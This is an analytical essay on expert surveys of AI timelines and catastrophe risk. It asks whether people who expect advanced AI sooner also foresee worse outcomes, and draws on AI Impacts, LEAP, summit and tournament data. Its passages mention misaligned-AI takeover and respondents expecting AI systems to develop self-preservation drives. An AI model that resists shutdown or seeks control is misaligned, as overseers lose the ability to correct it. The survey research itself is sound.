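A survey could measure this exposure by asking for two dates. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Computing*, the research organisation RAND asked experts when a quantum computer able to break current encryption might exist, when a standard set of replacements might be in use, and whether the two periods might overlap. The average date for the computer was 2033, although some answered "never". The time between an expert's two dates is a rough measure of how much harm that expert should expect.

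Switching to new encryption might also delay the quantum computer it protects against. The physicist Klaus Mølmer, a respondent in 2024, commented that once the new encryption is in place around the world, governments and sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a machine that factors large numbers. An expert who expects a fast switch could therefore give a later date for the machine and expect less harm from it.

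### Which of these does AI resemble?

The table compares the four hazards. As before, a negative sign means that earlier arrival goes with more harm. None of the surveys reports a correlation across experts between date and severity.

| Hazard | Source of the link | Sign | What experts were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Stress that builds up during the wait, if the slip-predictable model is right | Positive, or zero if size does not depend on the wait | Which models to believe, and with what weight |
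| Sea level | Date and height come from one curve | Negative | Height by 2100 and 2300 under stated emissions |
| Climate tipping points | Faster warming brings thresholds nearer and crosses more of them | Negative across amounts of warming, unknown within one | Chance of triggering each event under stated warming |
| Quantum computing | Data still under old encryption when the machine arrives | Zero for the power to break RSA, negative for the harm to society | Chance that the machine exists within 5 to 30 years |

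As with quantum computing, people are trying to build AI and experts disagree about when they will succeed. But cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break RSA. AI researchers have no comparable result about what a system more capable than people would do, so they disagree about severity as well as timing.

Sea level is the better comparison if AI's abilities and the harm it does grow together, year by year. An expert who expected faster progress would then give an earlier date for any level of ability and expect more harm by 2100. People who think most of the danger lies in one step, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, would reject this comparison because they would not expect harm to grow smoothly.

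If the danger depends mainly on what AI systems can do and which safeguards exist, AI is more like a tipping point. Survey designers could then copy Kriegler and colleagues by describing the abilities and safeguards, leaving out the year, and asking for the chance of a catastrophe. Choosing what to describe is difficult because AI researchers have no single measure like temperature, which climate scientists agree is a sensible measure of how strongly people are affecting the climate.

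The hardware overhang resembles the slip-predictable model, with unused computing power in place of stress. Seismologists checked their model against centuries of earthquakes, and it did poorly. No such record exists for the arrival of advanced AI, so experts cannot test these comparisons the same way and can keep whichever they prefer.

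## When AI researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, did they also come to expect worse outcomes?

AI researchers have answered nearly the same survey about advanced AI four times since 2016. Between the first survey and the fourth, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042. Their estimates of the chance of disaster changed much less. One of those estimates fell between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved furthest.

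### How the survey works

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the survey. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, conducted in October 2023. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of five conferences or in one journal. About 18,500 email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied. The researchers offered each respondent $50 because a pilot had shown that payment increased replies.

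The main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, even if nobody adopts it. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers may leave out any war or ban they expect to halt AI research. The survey is therefore poorly suited to finding experts who give late dates because they expect alarm about AI to slow its development.

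Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, F, to each person's pairs and average the curves. The group's date is the year t at which the average reaches 50%:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) = 0.5.$$

The year when the average curve reaches 50% can differ from the typical respondent's own 50% year, because a few people who are confident of a very early or very late date can shift the curve.

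| Survey | Venues | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), summarizes it. The analysis used 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

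### Severity from 2016 to 2023

The survey measures severity in two ways. In one question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This measures conditional severity, although the question doesn't include an arrival date.

Each respondent also gets one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". None of the three assumes that HLMI exists. The general version asks whether future AI advances will cause such an outcome, another asks whether human inability to control AI will cause it, and the third asks whether AI advances will cause it within 100 years. Because the 100-year version measures risk by a date, expecting advanced AI sooner could be enough to raise a respondent's estimate. The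 general version has no deadline, so if beliefs about timing and severity are separable, a change in expected dates should affect the answers only of people who had doubted that AI would ever become so capable.

| Severity question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
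| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% |

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome had also been 5% in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, yet no median probability changed and only one mean rose, by half a percentage point. The share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also fell slightly, so researchers had not simply become more hopeful. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the average respondent in 2023 gave 23% to an extremely good outcome, 29% to a good one, 21% to a neutral one and 18% to a bad one.

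These figures rule out a strong link, provided nothing else changed. McAleese estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. If so, AI arriving 13 years sooner would raise the risk by about 13 points. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by 0.5 points. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. This excludes a 13-point rise but allows a link of up to a third of a point per year of earlier arrival.

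The wording of the severity questions affects the answers more than the year of the survey does. In 2023, respondents gave an average probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome and 16% to extinction or disempowerment. The first figure should usually be higher, because "extremely bad" includes extinction and the question assumes that HLMI exists. Perhaps people give less to disaster when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, or perhaps some don't count disempowerment as extremely bad. Either way, with a seven-point gap between two questions in the same survey, it is hard to conclude much from changes of one or two points between surveys.

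Answers about what would happen after HLMI were also stable. Grace and colleagues asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20% each time. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, though the figure for thirty years rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022. So in 2023 researchers expected HLMI much sooner than before, but they didn't expect events after it to happen any faster. If they had thought that an early HLMI would leave people less time to react to what came next, these answers should have changed.

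### The fourth survey

In the December 2024 survey, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years closer, and this time expected severity also rose. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

Most of that jump comes from people answering in round numbers. They tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. With all three versions of the question combined, it rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If the answers were as spread out as in 2023, the 95% interval for that rise runs from just above zero to about three points, so there was probably a small real increase. The same rounding may have hidden a small increase in 2023, because people whose estimates had risen from 5% to 6% would probably still have written 5%.

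If the earlier date caused the whole increase on the general question, each year of earlier arrival added about 0.4 points. At that rate, the 13-year shift before 2023 should have added more than five points. The actual increase was about half a point, and five is outside the confidence interval. The changes are uncertain enough that a constant effect somewhat below 0.4 points per year could still fit both periods.

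Other worries did not grow. The share of researchers who thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years fell from 86% to 83%, and the share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Grace and colleagues warn that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. Researchers were still divided on the pace of AI in 2024. For the next five years, 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower progress, but the share who wanted it *much* slower rose from 5% to 9%.

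### Other explanations for the flat answers

Across the surveys, the average expected date moved earlier while the average expected severity stayed stable, as we would expect if people's beliefs about timing and severity are separable. But different people answered each survey, so average severity could also have stayed level because the new respondents were less worried about outcomes than the old ones.

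The most obvious change in the sample came in 2023, when the survey expanded from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking only at respondents who had published at the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, and found very similar opinions. The extra venues are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the people who publish at a given conference also change from year to year.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey, from 2019, that went back to some of the 2016 respondents and also recruited new ones. The new recruits gave 2060 as the 50% date, almost the same as the 2016 group. The people who answered both times moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Someone who compared only the two separate samples would have concluded that opinion had hardly changed. The returning group was probably small, since it was drawn from 352 people, so its 14-year shift may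 be partly noise.

It is harder to rule out that good news about safety offset the effect of earlier timelines. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, prominent people signed two open letters about AI's dangers, and governments in the US, UK and EU began to work on regulation. A researcher might have thought that HLMI in 2047 would be riskier than HLMI in 2060, but that the new attention had made both dates safer. Her severity estimate could then have stayed at 5% even though her beliefs about timing and severity were linked.

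If the link were as strong as McAleese's, though, the good news would have had to cut the risk by about 13 points in little more than a year. Researchers also did not appear to think that safety work had caught up. In 2023, 70% of them wanted society to give it a higher priority than it then had, slightly more than in 2022, and 72% did in 2024. This counts against a large offset, but a small one could still have hidden a weak link, which no series of separate surveys could detect.

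### Dates that depend on the question

Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. They gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

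Changing the wording therefore moved the forecast by more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording doesn't explain the change between surveys, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time, and even the later of the two answers in 2023 was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But the effect of wording suggests that many researchers have no firm date in mind, and a loosely held date may not much influence their other beliefs.

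The random assignment also makes it possible to test whether naming an early date makes people expect worse outcomes. If it does, the half who received fixed probabilities, and so tended to name earlier dates, should predict more severe outcomes than the other half. Finding no difference would not prove much, since the wording may change the date people write down without changing what they believe.

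An even larger gap separates HLMI from "full automation of labor", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2116, nearly 70 years after HLMI, although the two definitions sound almost the same. In the 2024 survey it was 2098, still 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations", or imagine employers adopting the machines. They also answer questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs first, which might make full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

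Estimates of the probability of extinction can be just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, because they would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have not, although they have presumably come across other unlikely events in the process.

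### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Scientific American ran an article on the 2023 results under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The surveys would overstate the risk if people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. Only 15% of the people contacted responded, so this bias could be large.

AI Impacts replies that most people don't know they will face questions about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a main question answered it. If the missing people were the least worried of all, with 5% dropping out and another 5% skipping the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at roughly the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

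The strongest part of the reply concerns respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that their median was also 5%, even though they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

This is good evidence that the 5% median in 2023 was not the result of worried people being much more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about the change in 2024, because AI Impacts wrote the reply before it published the fourth survey, for which the response rate had fallen to 10%. So many answers are close to the median that a modest increase in the share of worried respondents could have moved it from 5% to 10%. The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at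 the venues the survey draws on.

Bias can also affect the predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. These researchers might expect HLMI too soon whether or not they fear it. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about a problem she thinks is nearly certain, such as fraud.

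### Asking the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the panel in 2025 to survey AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first round about how large AI's impact would be by 2040.

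The question uses statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both rounds, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

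| Group | Average expected level, mid-2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Over nine months, the same people came to expect a larger impact, so new respondents can't explain the change. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%, and experts now give level 10 an 11% chance on average.

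The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so it would rank a cure for most diseases alongside a global catastrophe. In the same round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. The question also has a fixed deadline, so expecting AI sooner could raise the answers even if expected severity stayed the same. The panel's forecasts for stated scenarios of AI progress are better for separating timing from severity.

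LEAP's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are later than the latest HLMI date. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

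The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, so it is not a 50% date in the sense used by the AI Impacts surveys. An expert who gave the median answers would see a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts her overall 50% date in the late 2050s. That is about fifteen years after the HLMI date from the 2024 survey, although HLMI also covers physical work and ought to be harder to achieve.

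Part of the difference may come from asking what other panelists will say, since a panel could take years to agree that AGI has arrived. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier result from this form of question and reworded the report after a critic objected. The new wording made clear that experts had predicted their colleagues' opinions and had not given a plain probability.

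The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI will progress. During the eighth round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure had been 1.5 hours when the round opened. Before the round closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

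## Do AI experts who expect advanced AI sooner expect worse outcomes?

In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk, people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak. The organisers collected both answers from each person, which is necessary because a group's average date and average risk can't show whether the members who expect advanced AI soonest are also the most worried. Comparisons between other groups of experts give mixed results, partly because the groups differ in many ways besides when they expect advanced AI.

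### The summit survey

The median attendee saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers adopt it. Attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

The correlation between the two answers was r = −0.25, or about 6% of the variation in risk. To see how precise this figure is, statisticians first convert r to a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

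$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Here z is −0.255 and the standard error is 0.134. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back to a correlation, gives a 95% interval from −0.48 to +0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with a moderate negative correlation and with none.

A weak correlation can still mean a large difference in risk. The slope of the best-fitting line is r multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of the risks to that of the dates. The standard deviation of the risks is 24 percentage points, and that of the dates is probably about four years, since the middle half run from 2031 to 2036. These figures imply that attendees whose date is one year earlier give a risk about 1.5 points higher on average, with an interval from roughly zero to three points. McAleese's assumption of one point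 a year falls within that interval, although it describes how the risk itself would change with the date rather than how attendees differ from each other.

### How much could the 2100 deadline explain?

The summit question was about risk by 2100, so attendees who expected AGI later could have given lower estimates just because they saw a greater chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. This effect would be small, since most attendees expected AGI long before 2100. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2100 fell steadily from 100% for the person with the earliest date, 2027, to 80% for the person with the latest, 2045. If how bad people expected AGI to be, should it arrive, were unrelated to their dates, the deadline would produce a correlation of only about −0.07 between dates and risk estimates.

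An earlier AGI also leaves more years for harm before 2100. If AGI posed the same risk every year after it arrived, at a level that gives the average attendee a 34% risk, the risk by 2100 would be 37% for an arrival in 2027 and 29% for one in 2045. That would also produce a correlation of about −0.07. Both assumptions exaggerate the effect, because few people who name a date in the 2030s are likely to see a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive until the next century, and many who worry about AI expect most of the danger soon after it arrives. The 2100 deadline therefore probably explains only a small part of the correlation, although the correlation is itself small.

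Other features of the question may have weakened the correlation. The question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability of full extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. Some didn't count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still had a large influence. If a quarter of the variation in the risk estimates came from such differences in interpretation, and these were unrelated to when attendees expected advanced AI, the correlation without them would be about −0.29.

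The attendees' spending priorities fit the same pattern. Those who expected AGI in 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending fewer. But someone who expects AGI soon might want more work on this only because there is less time to do it, and someone who expects it later might think misalignment is just as dangerous but that other risks get too little attention.

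### How the choice of experts can hide a link

The people at the summit were not typical AI experts. A commenter on the results noted that people who think AGI is very far away or harmless have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. Selection on either belief can make the link between timelines and expected outcomes look weaker than it is among experts in general.

If nearly everyone in a sample expects AGI within a few years of 2033, there is little variation in dates for differences in risk to follow. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the slope and the scatter around it are the same everywhere, and the dates in the wider population are k times as spread out as in the sample, the correlation in the population is

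$$R = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}.$$

If r is −0.25 and k is 3, R is −0.61. AI researchers' dates probably vary more than three times as much as the attendees'. But the slope is unlikely to stay constant over such a range, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 would then put the risk below zero. The formula shows how much selection could weaken the observed correlation, but it doesn't estimate the true one.

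A different problem arises if people can enter a field for either of two reasons, because this can reverse the correlation between those reasons among the people in the field. In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, 100 expect AGI early and 100 expect it late. Sixty of the early group think AGI very dangerous, as do 40 of the late group. The correlation between expected date and perceived danger is −0.2, meaning that those with earlier dates tend to be more worried. If everyone who expects AGI early or thinks it very dangerous goes to work on AI safety, and the other 60 don't, the field has 140 researchers. Among them, 60% of those with early dates think AGI very dangerous, compared with all of those with late dates. The correlation is now +0.4, because the only people with late dates who joined were those who think AGI very dangerous.

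Social ties could have the opposite effect. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of views and had given them memos by prominent members of the same community. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Even so, if the same discussions had led a group of colleagues to expect both short timelines and high risk, while other attendees had come to expect neither, the correlation would partly reflect social ties.

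### Four groups from 2012 and 2013

A wider range of experts would help with some of these problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups with very different backgrounds. One had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants doubted that progress would be easy. Another had attended conferences on AGI, a goal that most AI researchers had set aside at the time. The other two were members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

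For Müller and Bostrom, a machine counted as HLMI if it could match an ordinary person's performance in most professions, a less demanding definition than AI Impacts used. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they also assumed HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because of that assumption, differences in dates can't affect these answers simply by changing the chance that HLMI arrives.

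| Group | Replies | Median date | Mean date | Extremely bad outcome, mean | Far surpasses people within 30 years of HLMI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2073 | 24% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2092 | 18% | 60% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2072 | 8% | 50% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2097 | 6% | 55% |

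The group with the earliest median date for advanced AI gave the highest probability of an extremely bad outcome, and the two groups with the latest median dates gave the lowest. Across the four groups, the correlation between median date and this probability is −0.89, but with mean dates it is only −0.34. The most cited authors and the AGI conference group have almost the same mean date, but the AGI group gave a probability three times as high. Because there are only four groups, a single group can determine the result.

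The AGI group also gave 28% to an extremely good outcome, so more than half of its probability was on the two extremes, compared with 28% to 37% in the other groups. It was much more confident that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of HLMI. A belief that AI will become extremely powerful could be a shared reason for all of this, including the early date, like the volcanologists' beliefs about magma.

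Müller and Bostrom describe the difference in expected outcomes as one between theoretical and technical groups, and count the AGI group as theoretical. But they also write that the vast majority of its members do technical work, so that explanation doesn't fit well. Willingness to reply may also matter. Müller and Bostrom had organised the theory conference and one of the AGI conferences, and these groups replied much more often than the others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, saying it was biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

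Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of the people who hadn't replied and pressed them for an answer, and three agreed. The two from the most-cited-authors group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the theory conference expected it later. Three answers are too few to tell whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

The group figures don't show whether individuals who expected advanced AI sooner also expected worse outcomes, and Müller and Bostrom do not report that correlation. They found no important connection between respondents' dates and the research methods those respondents considered promising. They posted their anonymous raw data online, so another researcher could calculate the correlation between dates and expected outcomes.

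Surveys have covered both the timing and the risks of advanced AI for more than fifty years. According to Müller and Bostrom, in 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave only the totals, so it's unclear whether the worried scientists were also the ones who expected intelligent machines soonest.

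### Researchers educated in Asia

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is much larger, and its respondents were invited regardless of whether they cared about existential risk. Grace and colleagues grouped them by the region where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also expected worse outcomes on some questions, but not on others.

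| Median answer | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 5% |
| Outcome bad on balance, assuming HLMI | 10% | 15% |
| Outcome good on balance, assuming HLMI | 30% | 25% |
| Extremely good outcome, assuming HLMI | 15% | 10% |

The people who expected HLMI sooner gave a higher risk on the extinction question but were, if anything, more hopeful on the question that assumes HLMI. Since respondents tend to give round numbers, the difference between 5% and 10% may also exaggerate a small difference in opinion. People educated in different regions may have read the questions differently or differ in their general optimism about technology, so the comparison would be hard to interpret even if all the answers agreed.

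Comparisons between other groups of researchers reveal little about timing. Researchers with more citations or more years in the field did not give significantly different dates. University and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction. People who had thought more about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less, but they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

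The figures for this group also conflict. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but in another, their median was 5%. These can't both be right, because if most answers are above 10%, the median is too.

Individual answers from this survey could give a far more precise result than the summit's. About 1,700 people gave a date for HLMI, and nearly everyone in the survey answered the question about outcomes, so a 95% interval for the correlation would extend only about 0.05 in each direction. An analyst would have to calculate the correlation separately for people asked for years and people asked for probabilities, since the wording of the date question alone moved the average forecast by 17 years. Grace and colleagues also recorded the answers of people who thought HLMI would never arrive as 100 million years. A few such values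 would dominate an ordinary correlation, but not a rank correlation.

### When AGI should arrive

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

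Field reports that the "tool" cluster preferred shorter AGI timelines. The question was about when people *should* build AGI, and the possible answers were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. People who consider AI safe would understandably want it sooner, but that doesn't mean they expect it sooner. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and dreads it, for example, could answer "never". The finding is therefore not evidence that people who expect AGI soon are less worried, which would be the opposite of the result from the summit.

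Another item comes closer to a forecast. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 to 5, and 42% agreed. The statement combines a belief about when AGI will arrive with a judgement about whether that is soon enough to worry about. A person who expects AGI in 2100 but wants to prepare now would disagree with it, and so would a person who expects it in 2030. The wording therefore accounts for part of any correlation between this item and worry about catastrophe.

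The table shows average agreement with three of Field's statements. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

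The statement about existing methods is perhaps the best clue to when respondents expect AGI, because someone who thinks no new discovery is necessary has a reason to expect it soon. Safety researchers agreed with the statement most and were the most worried about catastrophe. But there were only about ten of them, and most had taken part in the same fellowship. They had probably read and discussed many of the same arguments, which could have influenced their views on both subjects.

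Field also ran a small experiment that comes close to testing whether a vivid account of early AGI makes experts more worried. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near-future scenario. Another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no clear difference between the texts.

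The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, since 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. The scenario may also have failed to change when readers expected AGI. One participant objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph. If readers didn't come to expect AGI sooner, the fact that they stayed calm doesn't show whether an earlier date would have worried them.

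### Superforecasters and specialists

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics in the summer and autumn of 2022. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. They made their final forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release, so their predictions of when advanced AI would arrive are outdated, but the relation between those predictions and their risk estimates is still informative.

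Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report that AI specialists expected advanced AI sooner and gave much higher risks of extinction. The tournament's definition of extinction included a fall in the human population below 5,000. The AGI forecasts for 2070 and the forecasts that assume AGI come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
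|---|---|---|
| Date of an advanced AI that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100, as judged by Nick Bostrom | 75% | 87% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

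Most of the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters was about what happens after AGI arrives. The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. If different expected dates for AGI caused this gap, dividing each group's estimate by its probability of AGI by 2100 should remove most of it. The division gives 3.4% for the specialists and 0.5% for the superforecasters, still a sevenfold difference. This calculation is rough, because it divides one median by another and only five specialists answered the AGI question for 2100. But in the later survey, when everyone assumed AGI by 2070, the specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

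Some of the difference between superforecasters and specialists may concern how long the harm takes. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' answer but raised the specialists' by only a sixth. However, the question, as Hadshar reports it, is about "human extinction" and doesn't mention AI, so part of the increase could come from another century of exposure to other dangers. Superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same as their later answer for a world with AGI by 2070. If they counted every cause in both answers, assuming AGI by 2070 hardly changed their median forecast.

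Differences between superforecasters and experts could explain why early dates and high risks are correlated here. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and tended to doubt forecasts of both high risk and fast progress. Someone who generally gives dramatic events low probabilities will tend to predict a late date for AGI and a small chance of extinction, whether or not she thinks the two are connected.

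*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists didn't materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. Their forecasting record doesn't yet settle who is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

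### The sceptics and the concerned

Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project examined this disagreement through an adversarial collaboration between 22 sceptics and people concerned about AI. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

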